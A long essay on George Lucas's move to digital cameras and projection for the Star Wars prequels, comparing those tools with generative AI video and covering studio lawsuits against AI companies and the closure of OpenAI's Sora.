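The Danish director Thomas Vinterberg shot *The Celebration* (1998) with a small consumer video camera before Lucas made *Attack of the Clones*. Digital Camera World's *Sony built a camera for Star Wars Episode II* is therefore wrong to call Lucas's film the first feature-length film shot entirely with digital cameras. Other films shot with the Sony camera also reached cinemas before his. Live Design's *HD Not TV* reported in 2001 that two modest American films, *Jackpot* and *Session 9*, would be released first, and *Vidocq*, a French fantasy film full of digital effects, opened that September. Lucas had started filming in the summer of 2000, but his film needed almost two years of work.

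Foster, in *How George Lucas Pioneered the Use of Digital Video in Movies*, credits *Jackpot* with being first and makes a narrower claim for *Attack of the Clones*, calling it the first major Hollywood blockbuster shot digitally. That claim holds up better, with one small exception. Lucas told Magid that he had taken a shot of the Jedi temple from *The Phantom Menace*, erased the characters and put in new ones, so one set in the movie was originally shot on film.

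### Acting with things that weren't there

*The Phantom Menace* had already given a main role to a digital character, the clumsy alien Jar Jar Binks. Ahmed Best voiced Jar Jar and played him on set, giving the other actors someone to respond to, and ILM's animators then replaced Best with the digital character. Yoda, a puppet in the original trilogy, became fully digital in *Attack of the Clones*.

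Actors sometimes performed with almost no set. Post Magazine's *Lucasfilm declares war* describes a shot in which Samuel L. Jackson strides down a corridor of the galactic senate to meet Yoda. Jackson walked along a curved blue backdrop with a few extras behind him. ILM added the building, the distant senators and Yoda, combining about 40 elements. ILM's compositing supervisor considered it one of the most successful shots in the film because nothing about it looked unusual. Critics have been less kind about the overall results. PC Gamer's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like rejecting cars* (2026) says that the prequels put actors in front of technology that wasn't ready.

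Lucas also changed performances after filming. If he liked one actor in the first take of a conversation and the other in the fourth, ILM joined the two halves into a single shot. His team had tried this on *The Phantom Menace*. On *Attack of the Clones* it began as a fix for a continuity error, and Lucas liked it so much that he used it throughout, even in love scenes. He estimated that ILM had manipulated the performances in at least a third of the film's shots. Knoll considered these shots very easy, but they meant that an actor might appear to react to a line reading he or she had never heard.

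This makes effects shots hard to count, because many of them look like ordinary shots of people talking. *The Phantom Menace* had about 2,000. Knoll told Post Magazine that ILM did close to 2,200 for *Attack of the Clones* and that nearly 200 of them were left out of the film, which leaves about 2,000 again. Studio Daily gives 2,500 for *Revenge of the Sith*, which may include shots that Lucas cut. On these figures, the jump in effects came with *The Phantom Menace*, which Lucas shot on film, rather than with the later switch to digital cameras.

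The crew on set changed little. McCallum said he added a video engineer and hired one fewer film loader. Meyers hid the recorders and control equipment away from the set so that the shoot would feel normal, and focus pullers used familiar accessories. The crew filmed 36 to 42 set-ups a day.

Other departments had more to adjust to. High-definition pictures showed brushstrokes in the actors' make-up. Lucas softened some shots with filters, but he thought it was better for make-up artists and set builders to do more finished work. ILM's model makers also had to add detail, because film grain had helped miniatures look real. American Cinematographer explains that photographers usually shoot miniatures with long exposures to keep everything sharp, but the Sony cameras could not run slower than 24 frames per second. Crews therefore sometimes filmed one model three or four times, focusing at a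 different distance each time, and digital artists joined the sharp parts together. But the crews could at last see their lighting on a large monitor while they adjusted it, and the photographer Pat Sweeney told Magid that the experiment was "very successful" overall.

### Did it save money?

Lucas and McCallum both said that shooting digitally saved money, though their figures differ. In November 2000 Lucas said tape had cost about $15,000, compared with about $2.5 million for film stock and processing, according to *Lucas Says Digital Movies Will Arrive Faster Than Believed* (2000). By 2002 McCallum put the saving at about $1.8 million, in an interview that a forum member copied into *Film vs Video...THE LOOK* (2002). He said the crew had recorded 220 hours, equal to 1.2 million feet of film, on $16,000 worth of tape. A safety copy and a version for the editors brought this to $48,000.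 The hours and footage are consistent, since 35-millimetre film runs at 90 feet a minute and 1.2 million feet would last about 222 hours. Later that year Lucas told Magid they had saved "millions and millions of dollars".

Press reports usually put the budget at about $115 million for each of the first two prequels and $113 million for the third. McCallum's saving is about 1.6% of the budget of *Attack of the Clones*, and Lucas's earlier figure is about 2.2%. Savings of that size are useful but would not determine whether someone could afford to make the film.

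These savings also cover only film stock, laboratories and transfers, so they don't show how the switch affected the total cost. ILM had to build a new system for handling high-definition footage. Judith Weaver, its executive producer for effects, told Magid that removing flaws film would have hidden, such as a smudge of Natalie Portman's eyeliner, "almost doubled our compositing time". McCallum's $1.8 million, spread over about 2,000 effects shots, comes to $900 a shot, which would probably pay for no more than a few days of one artist's work. The extra compositing could therefore have used up the whole saving.

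Digital shooting also had advantages, including saving the hour or so a day that the crew had spent reloading cameras. Thorpe had no doubt that it was cheaper, but he said that the amount saved depended on how a director worked. The cinematographer John Bailey, who shot the small drama *The Anniversary Party* (2001) on digital video, told Salon's *Film's not dead, damn it!* (2003) that, considering the time, effort and cost, he could just as well have used 16-millimetre film. Lucas probably did save something, because almost all his footage was going into a computer anyway. A director making a film with few effects had less reason to expect savings.

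### What cinematographers said

Many cinematographers objected to Lucas's camera, but few objected to computers. Steven Poster, a former president of the American Society of Cinematographers, complained to Salon that people used "digital cinema" to mean shooting, finishing or projecting a film. He had just finished *Stuart Little 2* digitally and expected this to become normal within a year or two. He was much less impressed by the cameras and the projectors, which cost around $150,000 a screen. MIT Technology Review's *Digital Cinema Take 2* noted that Roger Deakins, another sceptic, had used digital tools to create the look of *O Brother, Where Art Thou?*

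Wally Pfister, who shot *Memento*, said that being asked to use high-definition tape was like being asked to use "crayons rather than oil paints". He thought tape missed the texture and subtle shadows that film recorded. He also suspected the manufacturers' motives, pointing out that Sony and Panasonic made the cameras and that Sony owned a film studio. Poster suggested that film's slight wobble and shifting grain might engage audiences in ways nobody understood, though he had no evidence for this.

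Thorpe and Knoll, who had both worked on Lucas's camera, acknowledged weaknesses in its picture quality. Thorpe admitted that film still handled highlights better, and Knoll credited the good images in *Attack of the Clones* to its cinematographer, David Tattersall, who had adapted his lighting to the camera's weaknesses. Lucasfilm had also compared digital footage with several film formats after transferring all of it to film, and Meyers thought the digital pictures were better in many cases. But he had helped build the system, and the results of such a test depend heavily on what the testers choose to shoot.

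Lucas's position changed over time. Before *The Phantom Menace*, he told Magid that cinematographers were right to say digital pictures looked different, but wrong to think this made them bad. He compared the change to the move from black-and-white to colour, when cinematographers had applied their old principles to the new medium. In 2000 he said nobody could tell the difference, and by 2002 he was saying digital was much sharper. His first position was the most defensible and the closest to that of the cinematographer Emmanuel Lubezki, who had said digital was "not better or worse but different".

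McCallum took a harder line. He told Post Magazine that editors had been the people most hostile to computer editing, and that studios had worried about giving directors too many choices. He said cameramen were now making the same argument. Pfister and Poster, at least in public, complained about picture quality instead. Cinematographers had better reason to worry about control, because Tattersall took no part in post-production on *Attack of the Clones*, when ILM and a colourist settled the final look of his images.

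Directors also had doubts. Shortly before the film opened, Lucas invited a group of them to his ranch to compare digital work. He recalled that Martin Scorsese, Steven Spielberg and Oliver Stone "asked very hard questions".

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Pfister expected electronic cameras to replace film within 15 to 20 years, but he didn't want to use the ones available in 2003. That was reasonable, given the image information lost in recording to tape. Lucas accepted the faults because he expected Sony to fix them, and it had fixed several by *Revenge of the Sith*. He also told Magid that he thought of a cinematographer as an artist, not a technician, and that what mattered was deciding on the lighting and composition. His answer assumed that a person would still make those decisions, which was true with these cameras.

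## How generative AI differs from the digital tools Lucas backed

With Lucas's digital cameras, a director still had to put something in front of the lens. A generative video model can produce footage from only a request, and it makes up whatever the request leaves out. This is the main reason to doubt that AI continues the tools Lucas backed. But AI software that traces an actor's outline or adjusts an accent fits into a production much as Avid's editing systems did, so his claim of continuity holds much better for these tools than for generative video. His claim that AI makes films easier to make is plausible, but few figures support it.

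### How a video model makes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from spoiled clips, and can then make new clips by starting from nothing but noise. Training goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects a huge number of video clips with captions that describe them. Another AI model often writes the captions.
2. A program called an encoder squeezes each clip into a smaller block of numbers, the latent. Five seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames per second contain about 746 million colour values. A typical encoder divides the width and height by 8 and the number of frames by 4, then stores 16 numbers at each remaining point. That makes about 15.6 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original.
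3. The computer mixes random noise into the latent. If c is one of the clean numbers, n is a random number and t is the share of noise, the mixture is x = (1 − t)c + tn.
4. A neural network receives the noisy latent, the value of t and the caption, and estimates n − c, the gap between the noise and the clean clip. The computer compares this estimate with the right answer and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, or weights, to reduce the error. Then it moves on to another clip.

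Suppose c is 0.6, n is −1 and t is 0.75. The mixture is 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.6. A perfect network would estimate the gap as −1.6, and subtracting 0.75 × −1.6 from −0.6 gives back the original 0.6. The network receives only the mixture, not c or n, so it has to estimate the gap from the surrounding numbers, the caption and patterns learned from other clips.

Once the network is good at this, it can work on a latent that never had a clip in it:

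1. The software turns the user's request into numbers that the network can use, and fills a fresh latent with noise.
2. The network estimates the gap twice, once with the request and once without it.
3. The computer exaggerates the difference that the request made, using the formula v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀). Here v₀ is the estimate without the request, v₁ is the estimate with it, and w sets how strongly the request should count. If the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.3 and w is 5, the result is 0.7.
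4. The computer subtracts a small fraction of v from the latent, which removes a little of the noise. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often several dozen times.
5. A decoder, the encoder's counterpart, expands the finished latent into frames.

The early rounds set the broad layout, and the later ones fill in texture. The network usually works on all the frames together, which helps keep a face the same throughout the clip. ILM's artists would have built a digital desert and placed a virtual camera in it, but the network never does this.

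### Compared with compositing

Compositing, as Porter and Duff described it, starts from layers that people have already made. Someone who asks a video model for a desert at dusk has specified only the setting and the time of day. The model determines the rest, including the height of the dunes and the position of the camera, and these details change when it starts from different noise. Users can narrow the range of results with a longer request, a reference photograph or a finished first frame, but the model still fills in many details.

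Film studios have complained about this in court. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, and alleged that its pictures often contained "background elements, costumes, and accessories beyond what was specified in the prompt". The studios argued that the extra detail must have come from their films. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, quotes the allegation.

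Still, film-makers did not decide every detail before AI either. A camera records unplanned details such as clouds, and Lucas welcomed such accidents. He also found some of his performances by choosing among takes, and a director who generates twenty deserts and keeps one is working a little like that. But the unplanned details in Lucas's films came from the weather and from actors he had hired, whereas a model's come from patterns in other people's pictures.

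Changing one element is also harder. In a composite, an artist can repaint a spaceship and leave the sky alone, but a video model's latent has no separate layer for the ship. Each round of noise removal depends on the whole picture, so changing "red ship" to "blue ship" in the prompt may move the clouds too, even if the model starts from identical noise.

Film-makers can work around this by marking out an area with a matte and having the model redo only that area, although shadows and reflections elsewhere may then no longer match. They can also generate the ship and the sky separately and composite them, which restores most of the artist's control. Generative AI therefore differs sharply from compositing when it produces a whole clip at once, but much less when it produces one element of a conventional shot.

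The question of where a generated picture comes from is harder to avoid. A production that composites a shot can name the maker of each layer, but a video model's training clips all affect the same set of weights, and a generated desert doesn't come with a list of the clips that influenced it. Tracing the desert back to particular clips is a difficult problem, and compositing it behind a real actor does not solve it.

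### AI that works like the older tools

Rotoscoping is the best example in Lucas's favor. To rotoscope a shot, an artist traces an actor or other element frame by frame so that a compositor can replace the background. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, a post on a Duke University technology-policy blog, writes that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used software from the company Runway to automate this work. The film came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and largely escaped criticism for using AI.

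Such software produces a matte, which a compositor can store as an ordinary alpha channel. An artist can see where the outline is wrong and fix it without touching anything else, and everything the audience sees still comes from the production's own footage. This use of AI clearly continues earlier practice, since optical printing and digital compositing also needed mattes, and AI supplies them faster.

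Voice software is a less clear-cut example. Dávid Jancsó, who edited *The Brutalist*, said the production fed recordings of him speaking Hungarian into a Respeecher model to modify Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian accents. *Emilia Pérez* used the same company's software to extend an actress's vocal range. Both productions knew whose voices they were using and which lines they were changing. Hannan reports that viewers still argued over whether the software undermined the acting.

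On the prequels, Lucas often joined actors' best takes into one shot, and David Fincher has used AI for something similar. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Creative & media*, Fincher said in November 2026 that AI had matched dialogue from different takes to the actors' lip movements in his Netflix film *Cliff Booth*. Lucas would surely have liked a tool that could also adjust the actors' mouths. Early viewers of the film said they could see signs of generative AI.

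ILM's de-ageing of Harrison Ford for *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* falls between generative AI and the digital tools Lucas backed. Rob Bredow, a senior Lucasfilm executive, says ILM's artists combined hand-tuned AI models with fully computer-generated performances. The models made some of the picture, but artists adjusted them for one actor in one film and could use ordinary computer graphics where the models failed.

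Audiences seem to make a similar distinction. In a British YouGov poll cited by Hannan, 48% of respondents found it acceptable for film-makers to use AI and 39% did not. A majority accepted it for dubbing and visual effects, but respondents were far less willing to accept AI that generated new characters and footage or replaced actors. In an iHeartMedia study, 75% of respondents said they did not want AI in their media at all, but the question was so broad that people who accept AI dubbing might well have given that answer.

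### ILM's *Field Guide*

Bredow made the argument for continuity more fully than Lucas has. In a TED talk, which he describes on his website in *TED 2025*, he said that ILM's biggest advances came when experienced artists worked with new technology. For *Jurassic Park*, ILM built a "dinosaur input device" that let stop-motion animators pose a model dinosaur by hand, as they always had, and copied the pose into computer graphics.

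To show what generative AI could do, Bredow screened *Star Wars: Field Guide*, a short experimental film by the ILM artist Landis Fields. It imagines the creatures a probe droid might find on a new planet. Fields made it with generative tools that take written prompts. Bredow called it a moving mood board and stressed that it was not a finished product or a set of final creature designs. He wrote that if Lucasfilm took the idea further, it would want a character designer, a cinematographer and a location scout, among others.

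PC Gamer's Joshua Wolens, writing a little over a year later, called the film a "risible display of AI-generated 'aliens'" and said that with it Lucasfilm had "declared creative bankruptcy". He judges a sketch as though it were a finished film, but Lucasfilm chose to show it in public, at a talk about the future of artists' work, and a company known for creature design should have expected people to judge the creatures.

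Bredow himself wrote that "current text prompts aren't a good way for talented artists to make movies," and said he had shown the test partly to push technology companies to build better tools. The dinosaur input device, his own example, let an animator decide how far a leg should bend. With a text prompt, an artist can ask for a creature that walks heavily, but the model determines how it moves. Bredow's argument that artists direct the tools therefore fits the dinosaurs of 1993 better than *Field Guide*. For generative AI, the argument is still partly a request for developers to build tools that artists can direct.

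Lucasfilm's next film may not use AI much. Shawn Levy, who is directing *Star Wars: Starfighter* for release in May 2027, told Variety that he had not yet used AI "in any meaningful way" in his storytelling, according to WDW News Today. He expects to use it eventually and thinks it could become an essential tool. The film's effects work could still involve machine learning, such as rotoscoping software that saves time without the director giving it much thought.

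Steven Spielberg, whose *Jurassic Park* helped advance digital effects, has tried to separate using AI as a tool from letting it make creative decisions. GB News' *Steven Spielberg shares true feelings on AI takeover of Hollywood creative jobs* (2026) reports his remarks on the IMO podcast. He would let AI do legwork such as scouting locations, and let a production designer keep it in a "large tool chest". He does not want it to write dialogue or tell him where to put the camera, and he rejects it as "the final word on anything creative".

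This rule clearly permits rotoscoping, but it is less clear whether it permits generated video. A director who rejects nineteen clips and keeps the twentieth has literally had the final word, yet the model probably determined where the camera went in all twenty. Spielberg's complaint about the camera suggests that a veto would not satisfy him, though it might satisfy Lucas, who liked to shoot first and decide later.

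The same difficulty arose with *Stop! That! Train!*. After an early reviewer said some shots looked like AI, director Adam Shankman replied that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI" and that human hands had made every shot. Hannan calls the statement carefully worded. A company that specialises in AI effects reportedly appears in the credits, and Shankman's wording does not rule out that AI helped make shots that a person conceived.

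### Learning from other people's work

Many critics of AI would object to it even if it gave artists perfect control, because models are trained on other people's work without consent. PC Gamer noted that this was not true of digital cameras. Wolens wrote that developers had made AI by "more-or-less stealing vast oceans of original, human-made work", and found it obtuse of Lucas not to address this.

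Lucas's defenders could answer that film-makers have always learned from other people's films. ILM's artists studied older effects, and the Computer Division built on published research. But researchers publish their methods so that others can use them, and an artist who studies a film does not usually copy it first. A developer has to copy the clips to train a model on them. A court ruling would settle whether that copying is lawful, but not whether it is fair to the people who made the clips.

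The objection also applies to companies whose tools look harmless. In July 2026 a car-photography company, Evox Productions, sued Runway, Stability AI and the art website DeviantArt, saying that they had trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The suit is not about Runway's rotoscoping tool, which was used on *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, but a film-maker who rents any Runway product is supporting a company accused in the suit.

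### Disney as plaintiff and customer

Disney, Lucasfilm's owner, has gone to court against some AI companies while making deals with others.

| Company | Disney's dealings with it | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Sued in June 2025, with Universal | Evidence-gathering under way in autumn 2026, no ruling on training |
| MiniMax | Sued in September 2025, with Universal and Warner Bros. | Case going ahead after a ruling in May 2026 |
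| Google | Accused of copyright infringement on a massive scale | Accusation still standing in January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agreed to license characters and buy a stake | Deal abandoned in March 2026 |

Midjourney sells an image generator, and later added video. Disney and Universal said in their complaint that Midjourney sought "to reap the rewards" of their creative investment. The studios say its models can produce characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney separately a few months later, and the court joined the two cases. Law360's *Disney Enterprises Inc. et al v. Midjourney Inc* lists Lucasfilm among the companies in the case, so the company Lucas founded has a direct interest in a lawsuit over how AI companies use films.

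The studios' lawsuits focus mostly on the pictures that users generate, though they also claim that the AI companies scraped and copied their films. Earlier plaintiffs had concentrated on training, as Bloomberg pointed out in *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). The focus on output makes sense for owners of famous characters, since a judge can recognise Darth Vader in a generated picture. A documentary-maker whose desert footage helped train a model to depict sand has no similarly recognisable picture to show.

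Midjourney says its training is fair use under copyright law. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) sums up part of its defence as the view that creating new technologies requires some limited use of copyrighted material. The company has also tried to use the studios' own use of AI in its defence. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their AI use but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

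Moon (2026) reported in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that Midjourney asked the court in July to broaden its June order. That order covered only AI work that led to pictures and video for consumers. According to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian account of the dispute, the company found this unfair because, it argued, if the studios had trained models on unlicensed work for internal storyboards, that would show the whole industry does what they were suing over. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had earlier called Midjourney's requests a fishing expedition. He said the studios did not want to stop AI or close Midjourney, only to stop it copying their films and shows.

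Using an AI tool is different from training one, though Midjourney's argument has some force as a charge of hypocrisy. *Field Guide* shows that an ILM artist used generative software, but Bredow's account does not identify the model or its training data.

The studios have had more success in obtaining Midjourney's data. On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an update from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that the copy must include the captions. A named person must also swear that Midjourney has left nothing out. With a composite, a producer could get the equivalent information by asking the effects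 supervisor.

The case is moving slowly. The original deadline for most evidence was 21 September, according to McKool Smith, a law firm that follows AI litigation. That was eight days before the judge approved the data agreement. By mid-October the district judge had still not ruled on Midjourney's July motion against the claim of contributory infringement, which would hold it responsible for helping its users to infringe. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) says that the motion relies on a recent Supreme Court case about an internet provider. The studios replied that the ruling does not protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Even if Midjourney wins on this point, it still faces a claim of direct infringement.

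Bloomberg's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that on 22 May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax. The company had advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' superheroes in its advertisements. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge let claims over both training and outputs go ahead, and rejected the defendants' argument that American courts had no power over them, citing their application for an American trademark. At this stage the studios only had to make plausible allegations, not prove them.

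In late 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters to it for its video generator, Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI discontinues support for Sora, winds down Disney deal* (2026) says the arrangement was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee. Around the same time, Disney was accusing Google and others of infringement, according to Caixin Global's *Global copyright fight heats up over AI content boom* (2026).

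Disney objects to AI companies using its characters without permission but is happy to let them do so on agreed terms, and the two positions are consistent. But a studio usually owns the copyright in a film, so it can license a character without asking the artists who designed it. Bredow wrote that AI film-making needs "clear permission of the talent involved", a stricter standard than the one Disney is defending in court.

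### What happened to Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the Disney deal ended too. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Disney's executives reportedly learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did.

OpenAI introduced the Sora model in early 2024 and in September 2025 launched an app in which people could generate short clips, insert themselves into them and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the app on 26 April and set 24 September as the closing date for the version that other companies' software could use.

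Cost was a large part of the reason. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, according to Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day*. Daily users peaked at about a million and later fell below 500,000. If the loss stayed roughly the same, OpenAI was losing about a dollar a day per user at the peak and more than two dollars after the drop.

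But OpenAI often spends heavily on products it believes in. It was short of computing power and faced strong competition from Anthropic in software for programmers and businesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* calls this pressure the decisive factor, but also mentions copyright trouble and fears that low-quality clips would harm OpenAI's reputation. The company moved Sora's computers to a new model for coding and business, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and cancelled plans to train another video model. The research team then worked on simulating the physical world for robots.

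Film Stories read too much into Sora's closure when it cited the closure as a reason to doubt that AI film-making is inevitable. When OpenAI gave up on Sora, its best video model ranked 19th on one leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, so film-makers still had several better suppliers. The closure does show that the price of a generated clip may not cover the cost of making it, so it could be risky for a studio to plan its budgets around such prices.

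Sora may also come back. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks to pass the model to a start-up. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, names the founders as Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, Bill Peebles, who had led Sora's research, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The founders want to turn Sora into a professional tool for film-makers, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. The two sides had not agreed whether the start-up would get the model's weights. The plan looks rather like Lucas's sale of his editing technology to Avid, in that a company would hand over a tool it could not make profitable to people who know the customers.

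Disney kept looking for partners and was talking to "a dozen companies" about AI, according to Stealth Optional's *Open AI's Sora Was Losing $1M per Day*, which retells the Journal's report. In August Disney announced an agreement that lets TikTok users work with material from hundreds of Disney films, including *Star Wars* titles, according to 毕's *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权"换轨"* (2026). The licence gives fans existing scenes, whereas Sora would have generated new ones.

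### How much time and money AI saves

People who use AI in film-making commonly say that it saves time or money, but seldom say how much. Hannan writes that Jancsó and the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* acknowledged such savings. He calls the benefits clear but gives no amounts for either film. Martin Scorsese, who once asked Lucas hard questions about digital film-making, has backed an AI image company and used its software to storyboard a new film, but Hannan gives no figure for any savings there either.

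Netflix has supplied one of the few numbers. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that generative AI had helped finish a shot of a collapsing building in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series, ten times faster than conventional effects tools would have, and that the series could not have afforded the shot otherwise. The figure comes from a company with an interest in cheaper effects, and it compares the work with a conventional version that nobody made. His second claim is perhaps more useful because, if it is true, AI let the makers include a shot they would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving them money. Lucas wanted much the same from cheap digital effects on his Young Indiana Jones series.

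A large saving on one task can also be a small one on a whole film. Suppose an effects shot takes 100 hours, including ten of rotoscoping. Software that does the rotoscoping ten times faster cuts the total to 91 hours, a saving of 9%. If an artist then spends five hours correcting bad outlines, the saving falls to 4%. Something like this happened on *Attack of the Clones*, where Lucas saved money on film stock but ILM spent more time on compositing. A fair account of AI's savings would include the time spent checking and repairing its output, the discarded clips and the price of the computing.

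*Field Guide* suggests that generative AI may be most useful, for now, for trying out ideas. One artist could show colleagues what a new *Star Wars* planet might feel like before anyone had designed a creature for it. That makes it easier to pitch a film, and perhaps easier to drop a bad idea early. Bredow still wanted a team to make the actual film.

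## Why cinemas switched to digital projection and film survived

In 1999, before he predicted that AI would prevail, Lucas predicted that cinemas would replace film projectors with digital ones within a few years. Cinemas made the switch about ten years later than he wanted, with better projectors than the ones he had promoted, and the studios paid most of the cost. Film almost disappeared from projection booths, but it survived in cameras because some directors insisted on using it.

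### Four cinemas in 1999

On 18 June 1999, a month after *The Phantom Menace* opened on film, four cinemas began showing it digitally, two in the Los Angeles area and two in New Jersey, near New York. The run ended on 16 July, according to Widescreen Review (1999). In each area, one cinema used a Texas Instruments projector and the other used one from Hughes-JVC, so the showings also tested two competing technologies.

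The Texas Instruments projector had three chips, for red, green and blue, each covered with 1.3 million tiny mirrors. Each mirror controlled one pixel, tilting one way to send light through the lens and the other way to send it elsewhere. The longer it faced the lens during a frame, the brighter the pixel looked. The Hughes-JVC machine drew the picture on three cathode-ray tubes, then used liquid crystals to copy the pattern onto light from a much stronger lamp. The mirror chips soon prevailed over this design, which produced a good picture but was hard to maintain in a working cinema, according to Cinepedia's *An Early History of Digital Cinema*.

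According to Magid, technicians made a copy of the film from the negative and transferred it to high-definition tape twice, once for each type of digital projector. They ran both projectors beside an ordinary film projector and adjusted the colours until all three pictures looked as similar as possible. The finished version, compressed and reduced to 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, went to the cinemas on 360-gigabyte arrays of twenty hard drives. A company called CineComm hoped to send later films by satellite.

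An assistant manager at a cinema in Burbank, California, told The Christian Science Monitor that every weekend show had sold out and weekday business had tripled from the week before (*At the movies, digital 'revolution' gets mixed reviews*, 1999). The staff kept a film projector ready in case the digital one failed. Some customers presumably came out of curiosity, and cinema owners soon gave up on charging more for digital shows. But McCallum, Lucas's producer, told Magid that the future had already arrived.

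### Lucas's two thousand screens

The film historian David Bordwell writes in *Pandora's Digital Box* that Lucas hoped 2,000 American screens would show *Attack of the Clones* digitally in 2002. By Bordwell's count, it opened digitally on 63, about 3% of that number. Just before the film opened, the Associated Press reporter Germain (2002), in *George Lucas new hope for digital cinema falls short*, wrote that Lucas had hoped for up to 500. Other counts are close to Bordwell's 63. The Digital Bits' *Across the Stars* (2022) lists 55 digital bookings in North America, and Screen Daily reported in June 2002 that the continent had 70 digital systems. Worldwide there were 116, and 103 of them showed the film.

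Lucas did speed up the switch a little. A Texas Instruments manager said that cinemas had installed 45 systems in the month before the release. But according to Screen Daily, Lucas had promised in 1999 to make no 35-millimetre prints of the third prequel, *Revenge of the Sith*. When it opened in 2005, fewer than 100 American screens could show it digitally.

Lucas blamed resistance to change. He told Germain that the industry had resisted sound films too, and that new technologies "are fought and fought and fought until finally, they can't fight anymore".

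Cinema owners had a simpler explanation, which was that they would have to buy the new projectors while distributors got the savings. A film projector cost between $20,000 and $50,000 and ran for many years. An early digital one cost $150,000 or more and didn't let cinemas sell more tickets or charge more for them. Distributors, the companies that rent films to cinemas, would no longer have to print and ship thousands of heavy reels. The largest distributors belong to the Hollywood studios. In strategy+business' *When Will Cinema Go Digital?*, consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton estimated that converting America's 36,000 screens would cost $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $140,000 to $190,000 each. The studios were spending more than $1 billion a year on prints, so even if they had given cinemas everything they saved, paying for the projectors would have taken five to seven years.

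The cinemas were also short of money. More than a dozen large American chains sought bankruptcy protection in the early 2000s after building too many multiplexes. John Fithian, who led the cinema owners' association, said he wouldn't install projectors "just for Star Wars". Richard Segal, the head of Odeon, Britain's largest chain, told a conference in June 2002 that until everyone involved had agreed on an economic model, "digital cinema is not inevitable".

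### A common standard

Cinemas had another good reason to wait: the equipment wasn't standardized. In early 2002, the roughly 40 digital installations used three compression methods and four file formats between them, and Lucasfilm had to release *Attack of the Clones* in all four formats. Cinema owners had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had to buy equipment for several rival digital sound systems.

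In March 2002 the major studios formed a joint company, Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), to write one specification for everybody. Its engineers tested equipment and consulted cinematographers, manufacturers and cinema owners. They had settled the main picture requirements by late 2003:

- a picture about 2,000 pixels wide (2K), with 4,000 (4K) as an option
- 12 bits for each colour value, where earlier systems had used 8, which raised the number of possible shades from 256 to 4,096
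- a compression method, JPEG 2000, that lets 2K and 4K projectors play the same file

Security took longer to settle. The studios wanted to encrypt every film so it would play only on approved equipment in a particular cinema, and to hide a mark in the picture that would identify where a pirate had filmed the screen. In December 2003 the American and European cinema owners' associations wrote to DCI to object. They asked who would control the security equipment inside a cinema, and when, if ever, it should be able to stop a show. Bordwell says the studios conceded fairly little. DCI announced its final specification on 27 July 2005, in a statement reproduced in Audioholics' *Movie Studios Agree on Digital Cinema Format for Films* (2005). The whole effort had cost $8.4 million, far less than the projectors would cost.

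Cinemas that waited benefited. If they had followed Lucas's advice in 2002, they would have paid about $150,000 a screen for projectors with less detail and fewer shades, and some would have bought into a format that was later abandoned. Projectors built to the new specification cost $70,000 to $100,000. Cinemas in countries such as China, India and Brazil had less to lose by buying early, because the early projectors often replaced worn prints or nothing at all. In 2004 China had more digital screens than the United States.

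### Who paid for the projectors

The studios also worked out how to share their savings. Under a virtual print fee, a distributor paid a set amount towards the projector each time a cinema booked one of its films in digital form. The first agreements date from 2005. Karagosian (2009), in *Digital Cinema Finance 101*, a guide for cinema owners, explains the arrangement, which usually worked like this:

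1. A go-between company, called a deployment entity, signed agreements with the studios that promised future fees.
2. It borrowed money against those promises and bought projectors, which it placed in cinemas.
3. A cinema booked a new film and received it on a hard drive.
4. The distributor paid the fee to the deployment entity, which used it to repay the loan.
5. The fees stopped once they had covered the agreed costs, or when the agreement ran out.

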